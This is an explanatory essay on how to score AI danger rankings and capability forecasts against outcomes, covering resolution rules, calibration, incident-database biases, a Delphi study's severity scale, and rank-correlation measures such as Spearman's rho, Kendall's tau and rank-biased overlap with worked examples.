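# Scoring AI danger rankings and capability forecasts after the fact

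## What evaluators predict and what it means to score it

AI evaluation is the practice of judging what an AI system can do and how much damage it might cause. An evaluator is anyone who does this work, including laboratories that test their models before release, government institutes that run their own tests, and expert panels and individual forecasters who work less closely with the models. Much of what evaluators publish is about the future, including danger rankings and capability forecasts. Danger rankings order models, capabilities or risks by how dangerous the evaluator expects them to prove. Capability forecasts state what AI will be able to do, by when, or how well it will do on a test. Scoring means using a stated method to compare each prediction with what happened and judge whether the evaluator was right.

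A dispute from 2026 shows why a method is necessary. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. It considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics answered that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did as well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not led to catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and traced part of the dispute to a mix-up over versions. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist by saying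 he was 50/50 on the question.

The two sides were scoring different predictions. Anthropic had made a claim about ability. The sceptics replied partly that another company's model had caused no realised harm, meaning damage that has occurred and can be attributed to a model. These observations can both be true. To judge who was right, we first have to settle what Anthropic predicted, in what form, and which events would count for or against it.

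### The forms a prediction can take

The loosest form of prediction is a ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons, and may revise their answers. The 272 participants rated the severity of AI risks over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Sorting 24 risks by average rating gives a danger ranking, with AI systems' dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks at the top.

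A threshold warning is a claim that a model has reached a defined level of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first OpenAI model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

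Other evaluators give a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

The same survey also asked experts to forecast quantities. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031, and experts give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A 25th percentile estimate would complete the interval. If progress turns out to be slow, a separate estimate of $46 billion replaces the $70 billion figure.

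Finally, evaluators predict when events will happen. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Each form allows some comparisons with events and rules out others.

| Form | What a scorer can compare | What stays open |
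|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The predicted order with the order that events produced, for instance by rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how far two orderings agree | Whether anything on the list was dangerous at all |
| Threshold warning | Warnings and all-clears with what each model turned out to be | How sure the evaluator was |
| Probability | Stated chances with how often such events happened, over many forecasts | Whether a single forecast of, say, 62% was right |
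| Quantity with an interval | The middle estimate with the outcome, and how often outcomes fall inside the intervals | What the evaluator expected far outside the interval |
| Date | The expected date with the actual one | The size of the error, for as long as the event has not happened |

Meteorologists worked through much of this long before anyone evaluated AI models. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, lists suitable methods for each type of forecast. For yes-or-no forecasts, it starts from four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives (events that were not forecast and did not occur). OpenAI's warning about Astra can count as one hit or one false alarm. To judge how well OpenAI warns in general, a scorer also needs to include the models OpenAI did not flag.

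Forecasts of dates are subject to censoring, which means that the event may not have happened by the day of scoring, so nobody knows when it will. The forecast can still be partly evaluated before then. The panel gave a 75% chance of a restricted release by the end of 2034, so if none has happened by then, that counts somewhat against the panel.

### What conversion loses

JWGFVR note that one type of forecast can often be turned into another by rearranging it, sorting it into categories or cutting it at a threshold. People may want to do this to put evaluators who answered in different forms in one league table, but the conversion permanently loses information. If a forecast of 62% is converted to "more likely than not", a reader who sees only the converted version can't recover the original number.

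The median expert gave a 62% probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public gave 35%. Converting these forecasts to yes or no with a cutoff at 50% produces yes, yes and no. This removes the difference between experts and superforecasters, and turns a difference of degree between experts and the public into a contradiction. If the event happens, the public's forecast will be scored as wrong, even though it gave the event a 35% chance.

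The same cutoff can make a good evaluator appear unable to spot dangerous models. Suppose an institute gives each of five models a 45% chance of proving dangerous, and two of them do. That is about as many as its forecasts implied. But converting those forecasts to yes-or-no calls turns them into five all-clears, two of them wrong.

Turning ratings into ranks creates a different problem, because it hides how small the gaps are. In the results of Saeri and colleagues, the top three risks tie at 3.49 and the fifth, false information, is at 3.44. A scorer who marked the panel down because the fifth risk did more harm than the first would be penalizing it for a gap of 0.05 on a five-point scale. Tied risks can also differ on other measures. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races, two of the tied risks, though the margins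 of error overlap.

Putting a probability into words is the least precise conversion in common use. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) retell an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The phrase's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Readers could misread "high risk" in a model's safety report in the same way, and people could later argue about what the evaluator meant.

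A probability sometimes has to be converted into a decision, as when a company must either release a model or hold it back. The sensible threshold is the probability at which the company would hold the model back, which may be far below 50% for a catastrophic outcome.

### Resolution, calibration, discrimination and baselines

The resolution of a bet or forecast is the decision, under the agreed rules, about what happened. If two friends bet on whether it will rain on Saturday and a few drops fall on one side of town, someone has to decide whether that counts as rain. (Meteorologists also use "resolution" to mean something else, a forecast's power to sort cases.) Good rules leave little to argue about. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers to ask what score the country will get in a named report on freedom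 in a named year. Even so, under its competition rules, Metaculus decides final resolutions at its sole discretion and can annul a question or declare it ambiguous.

A question's wording can lead to a resolution that goes against the common-sense reading. On 12 June 2026, just after the panel survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a government restricting an AI model, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because its question concerned a model's initial release and these models were already out. Other questions are resolved by opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical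 work, depends on whether more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that when some questions are resolved wrongly, forecasters can sometimes score better overall by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. According to training slides from the American weather research body UCAR (2018), a single observation cannot verify a probability forecast, and rare events need more data than common ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short-term questions about test scores may be poorly calibrated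 on when human-level AI will arrive, and no forecast of that date has resolved yet.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities or ranks to the cases that turn out badly. A nurse in an emergency department who sends the sickest patients in first shows discrimination, and can do this by putting patients in the right order without giving any percentages.

A baseline forecast is a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster should beat. For weather, one baseline is that tomorrow will be like today, and another is the long-run average for the time of year. Without a baseline, a forecaster can look skilled by answering easy questions. Anyone can forecast clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season and be right nearly every time. For many AI capability forecasts, the baseline is that the trend continues. Predictions from informed outsiders can also serve as a baseline. Chan's *Evaluating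 Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes that developers predict how their models will do on tests they have not yet run. These predictions could be compared with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as how much computing power was used to train the model. A developer who predicts worse than that group probably does not understand the model well.

An evaluator's forecasts can discriminate perfectly between dangerous and safe models and still be badly calibrated. Suppose ten models come out in a year and three prove dangerous. One evaluator had given those three 6%, 5% and 4%, and the other seven 1% each. A second had given the same three 99%, 98% and 97%, and the rest 90% each. Both ranked the dangerous models highest, so a score based on order alone gives both full marks. Yet the first evaluator's probabilities imply about one dangerous model in five such years, and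 the second's imply about nine in this year alone. A government that took either set of probabilities at face value would have prepared for far too few dangerous models or far too many.

Paleka and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, in which a forecaster is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope, and a forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance. One of the hundred wins, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite rating every cardinal the same. A rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The rival's calibration looks worse, because one of the five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%, but the rival's forecast is plainly more useful.

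Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) treats discrimination as a sign of how good a forecast could become after recalibration. If an evaluator's probabilities have always run too low, a reader who knows the track record can raise them. But if a forecast gives every candidate for pope the same probability, recalibration can't show which one is most likely to be elected.

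### What makes a score fair

A fair score meets four conditions. First, the scorer settles on the measure before seeing the outcomes. Reasonable measures can produce different winners, so a scorer who chooses one afterwards can choose the winner, perhaps without meaning to. If an old prediction came with no agreed measure, the scorer can still write one down before collecting the outcomes.

The measure must also match the question that the evaluator answered. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts which three risks concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth by rated severity. Scoring the list of concerns as a forecast of severity would misjudge the experts. Similarly, airport forecasters may warn of fog at fairly low odds because missing it can have such serious consequences. Some of their false alarms result from doing the job as set, and so do some of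 those raised by an evaluator whose task is to flag any model that might be catastrophic.

Forecasters encourage honest reporting with proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. Well-meant adjustments to the scoring can weaken this incentive. For example, a regulator might penalise developers more for underestimating a model's capabilities than for overestimating them, since underestimates can lead to the release of a harmful model. Chan points out that this creates a strong incentive to exaggerate, and suggests judging the reasoning behind predictions as well, or penalising consistent overestimates. It is probably simpler to have evaluators report plain probabilities and let whoever acts on them weigh the harm an underestimate could do.

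Finally, the scorer reports how uncertain the score is. JWGFVR recommends error bounds especially for rare events and for comparisons between forecasters, and scoring AI danger often involves both. Suppose three of forty models prove dangerous, and one institute had flagged two of them while another had flagged one. The first institute's hit rate is twice the second's because of a single model.

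## Deciding what counts as having proved dangerous

Scoring a danger ranking requires a record of how dangerous each item turned out to be. Scorers can build that record from four kinds of outcome: what a model can do in tests, how its developer classifies it, recorded incidents, and actual harm measured in deaths or money.

| Outcome | Who decides | What it misses | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
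| Capability in tests | The developer or a testing institute | Abilities the testers failed to draw out, and whether anyone uses them | Low if testers try too little, high if the test is easier than the real task |
| Developer's classification | The developer | Dangers outside the developer's own categories | Low if a high rating is costly, high if it brings publicity or protection from blame |
| Recorded incidents | Database editors and, increasingly, language models | Unreported, gradual and non-English cases | Low overall, though counts rise with press attention |
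| Realised harm | Courts, statisticians and finally the scorer | Harm in which nobody noticed the AI | Low if AI's part stays hidden, high if AI gets the blame for harm that would have happened anyway |

These outcomes can lead to different conclusions about whether the same model proved dangerous, as in the dispute over Mythos Preview. Test results are the fair outcome to use when scoring a claim about ability, but they can't show whether a forecast of deaths or losses was right.

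### Test results and developers' own ratings

Test results are plentiful and available long before most harm occurs. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few do so for tests of responsible behaviour. A scorer will therefore find more evidence about models' capabilities than about their safety.

A capability test understates the danger if the testers give up early or lack tools that an attacker would have. It overstates the danger if it is easier than a real attack, as when a practice network has nobody defending it but a bank's network would. An institute also has a conflict of interest if it forecasts a capability and then runs the test that settles the forecast.

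A developer's own rating, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, is public and dated, so forecasters can predict it directly. But relying on it lets the company judge its own model. The company may be tempted to rate the model low to avoid expensive safeguards or a delayed release, or high to advertise how powerful it is. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models and only the more cautious company gives its model the top rating. A scorer who relied on the ratings would mark down an evaluator who had correctly ranked them as equal.

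Companies' figures on misuse have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that the number of accounts Anthropic bans depends partly on how much the company invests in catching abuse. A company that looks harder for misuse can therefore appear to have the more dangerous model.

### What incident databases record

Developers have less control over incident databases. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database from news reports, merging reports of the same event into one entry. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the world's news automatically. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. A scorer's choice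 between the two can therefore change the number of incidents about tenfold.

The maintainers of incident databases acknowledge that their records are incomplete. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise describes the monitor's contents as a subset of what happens worldwide. The monitor also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, so a scorer who wants to count only realised harm has to remove them.

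Legal reporting duties won't fill the gap soon. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these duties. The European Union requires some providers to report serious incidents, but does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and neither imposes a duty to tell the public. The paper's co-authors include a member of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database.

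Some kinds of cases are more likely to be missing than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database has too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Trends are also unreliable, because more press attention raises the count even if nothing else changes, and reporters may lose interest in incidents as they become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that under-reporting is much the larger error.

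A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. Mengesha and colleagues separate these three factors. If incidents involving a chatbot double in a year when its use also doubles, the chatbot may be no more dangerous than before.

Even the unit of counting is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But they estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations, because a few drew on statements about many users. Three of the other entries described safety tests. The problem grew sixfold if we count entries, but at least five-thousandfold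 if we count estimated conversations.

Severity ratings also depend on judgement. The OECD monitor uses a language model to rate each event from three news articles when the event enters the database, usually within days. If investigators link a hospital outage to deaths a month later, the original rating may stay low. The MIT AI Incident Tracker also uses a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, cautions that nobody has completed a systematic validation of the tool, although the initiative reports elsewhere that its ratings agree with those of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other.

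*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the MIT data with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so a scorer who uses only the direct ratings may reach a different ranking from one who uses all three.

Someone also has to sort the incidents into risk categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of security risks with 6,639 incidents sorted by three language models. When people checked the sorting, the share of incidents that belonged in their assigned category ranged from 93% in the most accurate categories to 13% in the least accurate. Most of the records also came from databases of software flaws, and a flaw may never cause any damage. The two rankings agreed only weakly, but given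 these problems with the data, that is poor evidence that the experts were wrong.

Ranking models is harder still, because reports often leave out which model was involved. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool the scammer used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures, links each incident to the system's provider and deployer, but not to the supplier of any general-purpose model the system uses. Adding those suppliers didn't change the paper's results, but a ranking of models would depend on knowing who they are.

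### The Delphi study from the point of view of 2030

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, shows how these choices affect a real ranking. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The main results assume "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI.

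The mean severity is a weighted average of the levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example: 20 points on level 1, 30 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 15 on level 4 and 5 on level 5 make a mean of 2.55. The five highest-rated risks were:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
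| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ranking these five risks by that chance instead of by mean severity would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth. The intervals overlap so much that events could hardly prove either order wrong.

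A scorer in 2030 would have to place what happened on the same scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
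| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

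A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion doesn't fit any level, and the scale for property damage has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion. They raised the threshold to $100 billion because pilot testers found it too low and some existing risks did more than $10 billion of damage each year, but they left the level below unchanged. One panellist asked which category to choose for a loss in the gap. If AI-enabled cyberattacks cost $50 billion by 2030, one scorer could round down to "severe" and another up to "catastrophic".

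The panellists also seem to have read the threshold differently. Several published comments put it at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Fraud costing $25 billion a year would be a catastrophe on that reading, but it would fall in the gap for anyone who took the levels to mean losses in a single year. One panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded the catastrophic level. The panel's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore average estimates from people who thought losses had already passed the threshold with estimates from people who thought that was a remote prospect. A scorer who picks either reading will be judging some of the experts on a question they didn't answer.

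The other columns make comparison harder. A privacy breach affecting 1.1 million people and an event that kills half a million both count as "severe". Catastrophe also includes intangible equivalents, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be closer to 100 million deaths than one million. Researchers also disagree on how to weigh deaths against money. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major harm paired $100 billion of damage with 50 deaths, while the Delphi study pairs the same damage with a million deaths.

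The risk categories also overlap. Suppose a developer rushes out a model to beat a rival, and criminals use it to write malware that does $150 billion of damage. The event fits weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics. The panel's probabilities for those three categories add up to about 0.6 expected catastrophes, so the panel looks about right if the scorer counts the event once, but far too complacent if the scorer counts it three times. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* files each event under its most immediate cause. That rule would probably leave competitive dynamics with no events, because a race between developers does its damage through other failures.

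Incident counts would be an especially unfair way to score the panel's ranking. Competitive dynamics and power centralization, both in the panel's top four, fall under socioeconomic and environmental harms. That domain has only 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT data, compared with 567 for misuse by malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates direct environmental damage above "negligible" for only one incident, yet the panel gave environmental harm more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The panel may be wrong about these risks, but news reports of separate events are a poor way to test that.

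The order of the risks also depends on who answered. Experts rated only risks in their own field, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated AI's lack of transparency. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, so two risks may have different ratings partly because different people rated them.

The criterion matters too. Overreliance ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. All 272 experts could name it as a concern, but only the 111 who knew the subject rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were prominent in their minds, or that the severity scale leaves out some of what worries them. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, since none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers emotional dependence or lost skills. A scorer who counted only deaths and financial losses would favour the severity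 ranking from the start.

### Harm that AI adds

Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection to the survey on 17 June 2026, in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), which announced the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and might only have become associated with all of them because people are building it into practically everything.

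The study can't rule this out, because its panellists were not asked how likely the same harms would be without AI. At least one panellist asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The harm looks different if the alternative is a better blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover. Another panellist noted that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

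The score could depend on whether we count all the harm from crimes involving AI or only the harm AI added. Suppose cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, criminals use AI in half of it, and without AI the total would have been $90 billion. Over five years, crimes involving AI cost $250 billion, which is catastrophic on the scale, but AI added only $50 billion, which falls in the scale's gap. Experts who gave high probabilities would look accurate under the first count and alarmist under the second. The added harm better reflects what AI changed, but it is harder to measure because nobody can observe the world without AI.

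### Writing the resolution rule in advance

A resolution rule has to settle these matters before the outcomes are known. Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful template for the central question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is who or what is at risk, O is what exposes them to the harm, R is the harm to count, and T is the period. For cyberattacks, the question might be how much money organisations worldwide lost in total between October 2025 and September 2030 to attacks in which criminals used AI.

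The rule's writers must then set levels of harm with no gaps between them, and specify whether the levels apply to yearly or total losses and whether to adjust for inflation. If they include intangible harms, they should name an observable sign of each one, such as a cancelled national election. They must also specify whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm AI added. If they count only added harm, they must explain how to estimate the harm that would have happened without AI. If categories overlap, they should specify whether one event can count more than once.

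The people who apply the rule should preferably have neither made the forecasts nor built the models. The rule should specify who they are, which records they will use and when they will decide. They should decide well after the forecast period ends, because deaths and losses can take years to come to light. The rule must also specify what happens if a condition of the forecast fails. For example, a forecast might assume business as usual, a condition that fails if governments bring in new safeguards before 2030.

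A rule written now for the Delphi study would still come before most of the outcomes, but it can't change how the experts understood the questions in 2025. Where the wording allowed two readings, it is fairest to score the answers under both and publish both results.

The rule should let the judges leave a question unresolved. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. If the judges can say only that AI-enabled attacks cost between $1 billion and $500 billion, they should record the outcome as unknown. Recording it as "no catastrophe" would mark the experts wrong only because data were lacking.

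## Comparing a danger ranking with what happened

Once a scorer has determined how much harm each item on a danger ranking did, they can order the items by harm and compare that order with the evaluator's. Statisticians have many measures of agreement between two orderings. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions when one item did far more harm than all the others, and AI harm may well be that lopsided.

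Suppose two evaluators ranked eight AI capabilities, A to H, before anyone knew what they would cost.

| Capability | Harm ($ million) | Actual rank | Evaluator 1's rank | Evaluator 2's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| H | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

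Evaluator 1 ranked the worst of the eight capabilities fifth but put the other seven in the right order. Evaluator 2 ranked the worst one first but put the other seven in exactly the reverse order.

### Rho and tau

Spearman's rho starts from d, the difference between an item's predicted rank and its actual rank. For n items with no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Evaluator 1 placed A four ranks too low, which adds 16 to the sum of squares, and placed B, C, D and E one rank too high, which adds 1 each. The sum is 20, so rho is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. Evaluator 2 was off by six ranks on B and H, four on C and G, and two on D and F. The squares add up to 112, so rho is −0.33.

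Kendall's tau looks at pairs of items instead. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same item higher, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and again no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight items make 28 pairs. Evaluator 1 got four of them wrong (A against B, C, D and E), so tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. Evaluator 2 got only the seven pairs involving A right, so tau is (7 − 21)/28, or −0.50. These values mean that Evaluator 1 has an 86% chance of having a randomly chosen pair in the right order, and Evaluator 2 has a 25% chance.

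Tau and rho weight errors differently. A third evaluator who swapped each neighbouring pair, predicting B, A, D, C, F, E, H, G, would also have four discordant pairs and so the same tau as Evaluator 1. But their rho would be higher, at 0.90, because rho squares the rank errors, so one error of four ranks lowers it more than several errors of one rank.

Tau also tends to be smaller than the correlations most readers know. If forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with an ordinary correlation of r, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin r, according to *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. An ordinary correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a tau of about 0.49. Someone who compares one evaluator's tau with another's rho will probably underrate the first evaluator.

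Neither measure accounts for how much harm separates two items. Swapping A and B, which differ by $9.7 billion, lowers each score as much as swapping G and H, which differ by half a million dollars. Evaluator 1 looks skilled on rho and tau alone, and Evaluator 2 looks worse than someone guessing.

### When items tie

Both formulas need adjusting when items tie. For rho, the usual approach is to give tied items the average of the ranks they occupy and then calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For tau, the usual adjustment is tau-b:

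τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T is the number of pairs that tie only in the first ranking, and U is the number that tie only in the second. The Python library SciPy calculates this version, and SAS's *The CORR Procedure* gives an equivalent formula.

The top five risks in the Delphi study, three of which tied, show the effect of adjusting for ties. Five risks form ten pairs, and the three tied risks account for three of them. If events followed the panel's order in the other seven pairs, with no ties in the actual harm, tau-b would be 7/√(7 × 10), or 0.84. Tau-a, which divides by all ten pairs, would be 0.70.

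Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that tau-a, the average tau that would result from breaking the ties at random, suits comparisons in which one ranking is the reference. Tau-b, which corrects for the information lost to ties, suits two rankings with equal standing. Tau-a is the better choice for scoring an evaluator because what happened is the reference. Standard software computes tau-b by default, so a scorer who relies on it will report a higher number for any evaluator who did better than chance but left items tied.

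Breaking ties by a convenient rule is also risky. Corsi and Urbano compared search-engine results and found that breaking ties by document number inflated the agreement between lists, because it put tied documents in the same order in both. The same could happen with a numbered list of AI risks if the scorer used the numbering to break ties in both the ratings and the harm.

### Giving more weight to the top

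A top-weighted measure gives more weight to errors near the top of a ranking than to errors lower down. There are several such measures, and the scorer has to make at least one choice to use any of them. Under each of the four measures below, either Evaluator 1 or Evaluator 2 can win, depending on which defensible choice the scorer makes.

| Measure | Choice | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
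| Share of harm in the top k | k = 1 | 3% | 97% |
| | k = 5 | 99.97% | 96.6% |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain | Gain is harm in dollars | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| | Gain is a severity level | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Rank-biased overlap | p = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| | p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Weighted tau | Weight is 1/rank | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| | Weight is 1/rank² | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The share of harm in the top k is the simplest measure. The scorer adds up the harm done by the evaluator's k highest-ranked items and divides it by the total harm, here $10,358.5 million. For any k from 1 to 4, Evaluator 1's top k leaves out A and accounts for about 3% of the harm. At k = 5 it includes A, and Evaluator 1 moves ahead because Evaluator 2 ranked B last.

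Normalised discounted cumulative gain comes from research on search engines, where a useful result does less good the further down the page it appears. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each item a gain, such as the harm it did.
2. Divide the gain by log₂(position + 1), using the item's position in the evaluator's list. First place keeps the full gain, second place 63% of it, third place 50% and fifth place 39%.
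3. Add up the results.
4. Divide by the total that a perfect ordering would have earned.

Evaluator 1 put A fifth, so only about $3,869 million of its $10,000 million counts. The other seven capabilities bring the total to $4,202 million, which is 0.41 of the $10,217 million that a perfect ordering scores. Evaluator 2 put A first and the other seven in reverse order, and still scores $10,115 million, or 0.99 of the maximum.

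The winner changes if the gain is a severity level instead of a dollar amount. On the Delphi study's scale, A and B are both "severe" (level 4), C to F are "substantial" (3), and H is "minor" (2). G falls on the boundary between minor and substantial and is treated here as minor, but the winner is the same either way. A now counts for no more than B, and Evaluator 1 wins by 0.98 to 0.94. Even the worst possible ordering would score 0.85 on these gains, so both scores are less impressive than they look.

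Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed rank-biased overlap for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items (*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, 2010). At each depth d, the scorer counts the items that appear in the top d of both lists and divides by d. For Evaluator 1, this agreement is 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 at the first four depths, and 1 from the fifth onwards. For Evaluator 2, it starts at 1, falls to 1/4 at the fourth depth and returns to 1 only at the eighth. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these agreements, with weight (1 − p)p^(d−1) at depth d.

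The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and can be understood as the chance that someone reading down the list goes on to the next item. The average reader then looks at 1/(1 − p) items, which is two when p is 0.5 and ten when p is 0.9. In this example, Evaluator 2 wins if p is below about 0.84, and Evaluator 1 wins if it is higher.

Rank-biased overlap can also make poor rankings look good when both lists contain the same few items. Any two orderings of the same eight items overlap completely by depth eight, and the figures in the table make the usual assumption that this agreement continues below the end of the list. With p at 0.9, a random ordering would average 0.71, so Evaluator 1's 0.81 and Evaluator 2's 0.78 are much less impressive than they seem. With p at 0.5, a random ordering would average 0.25.

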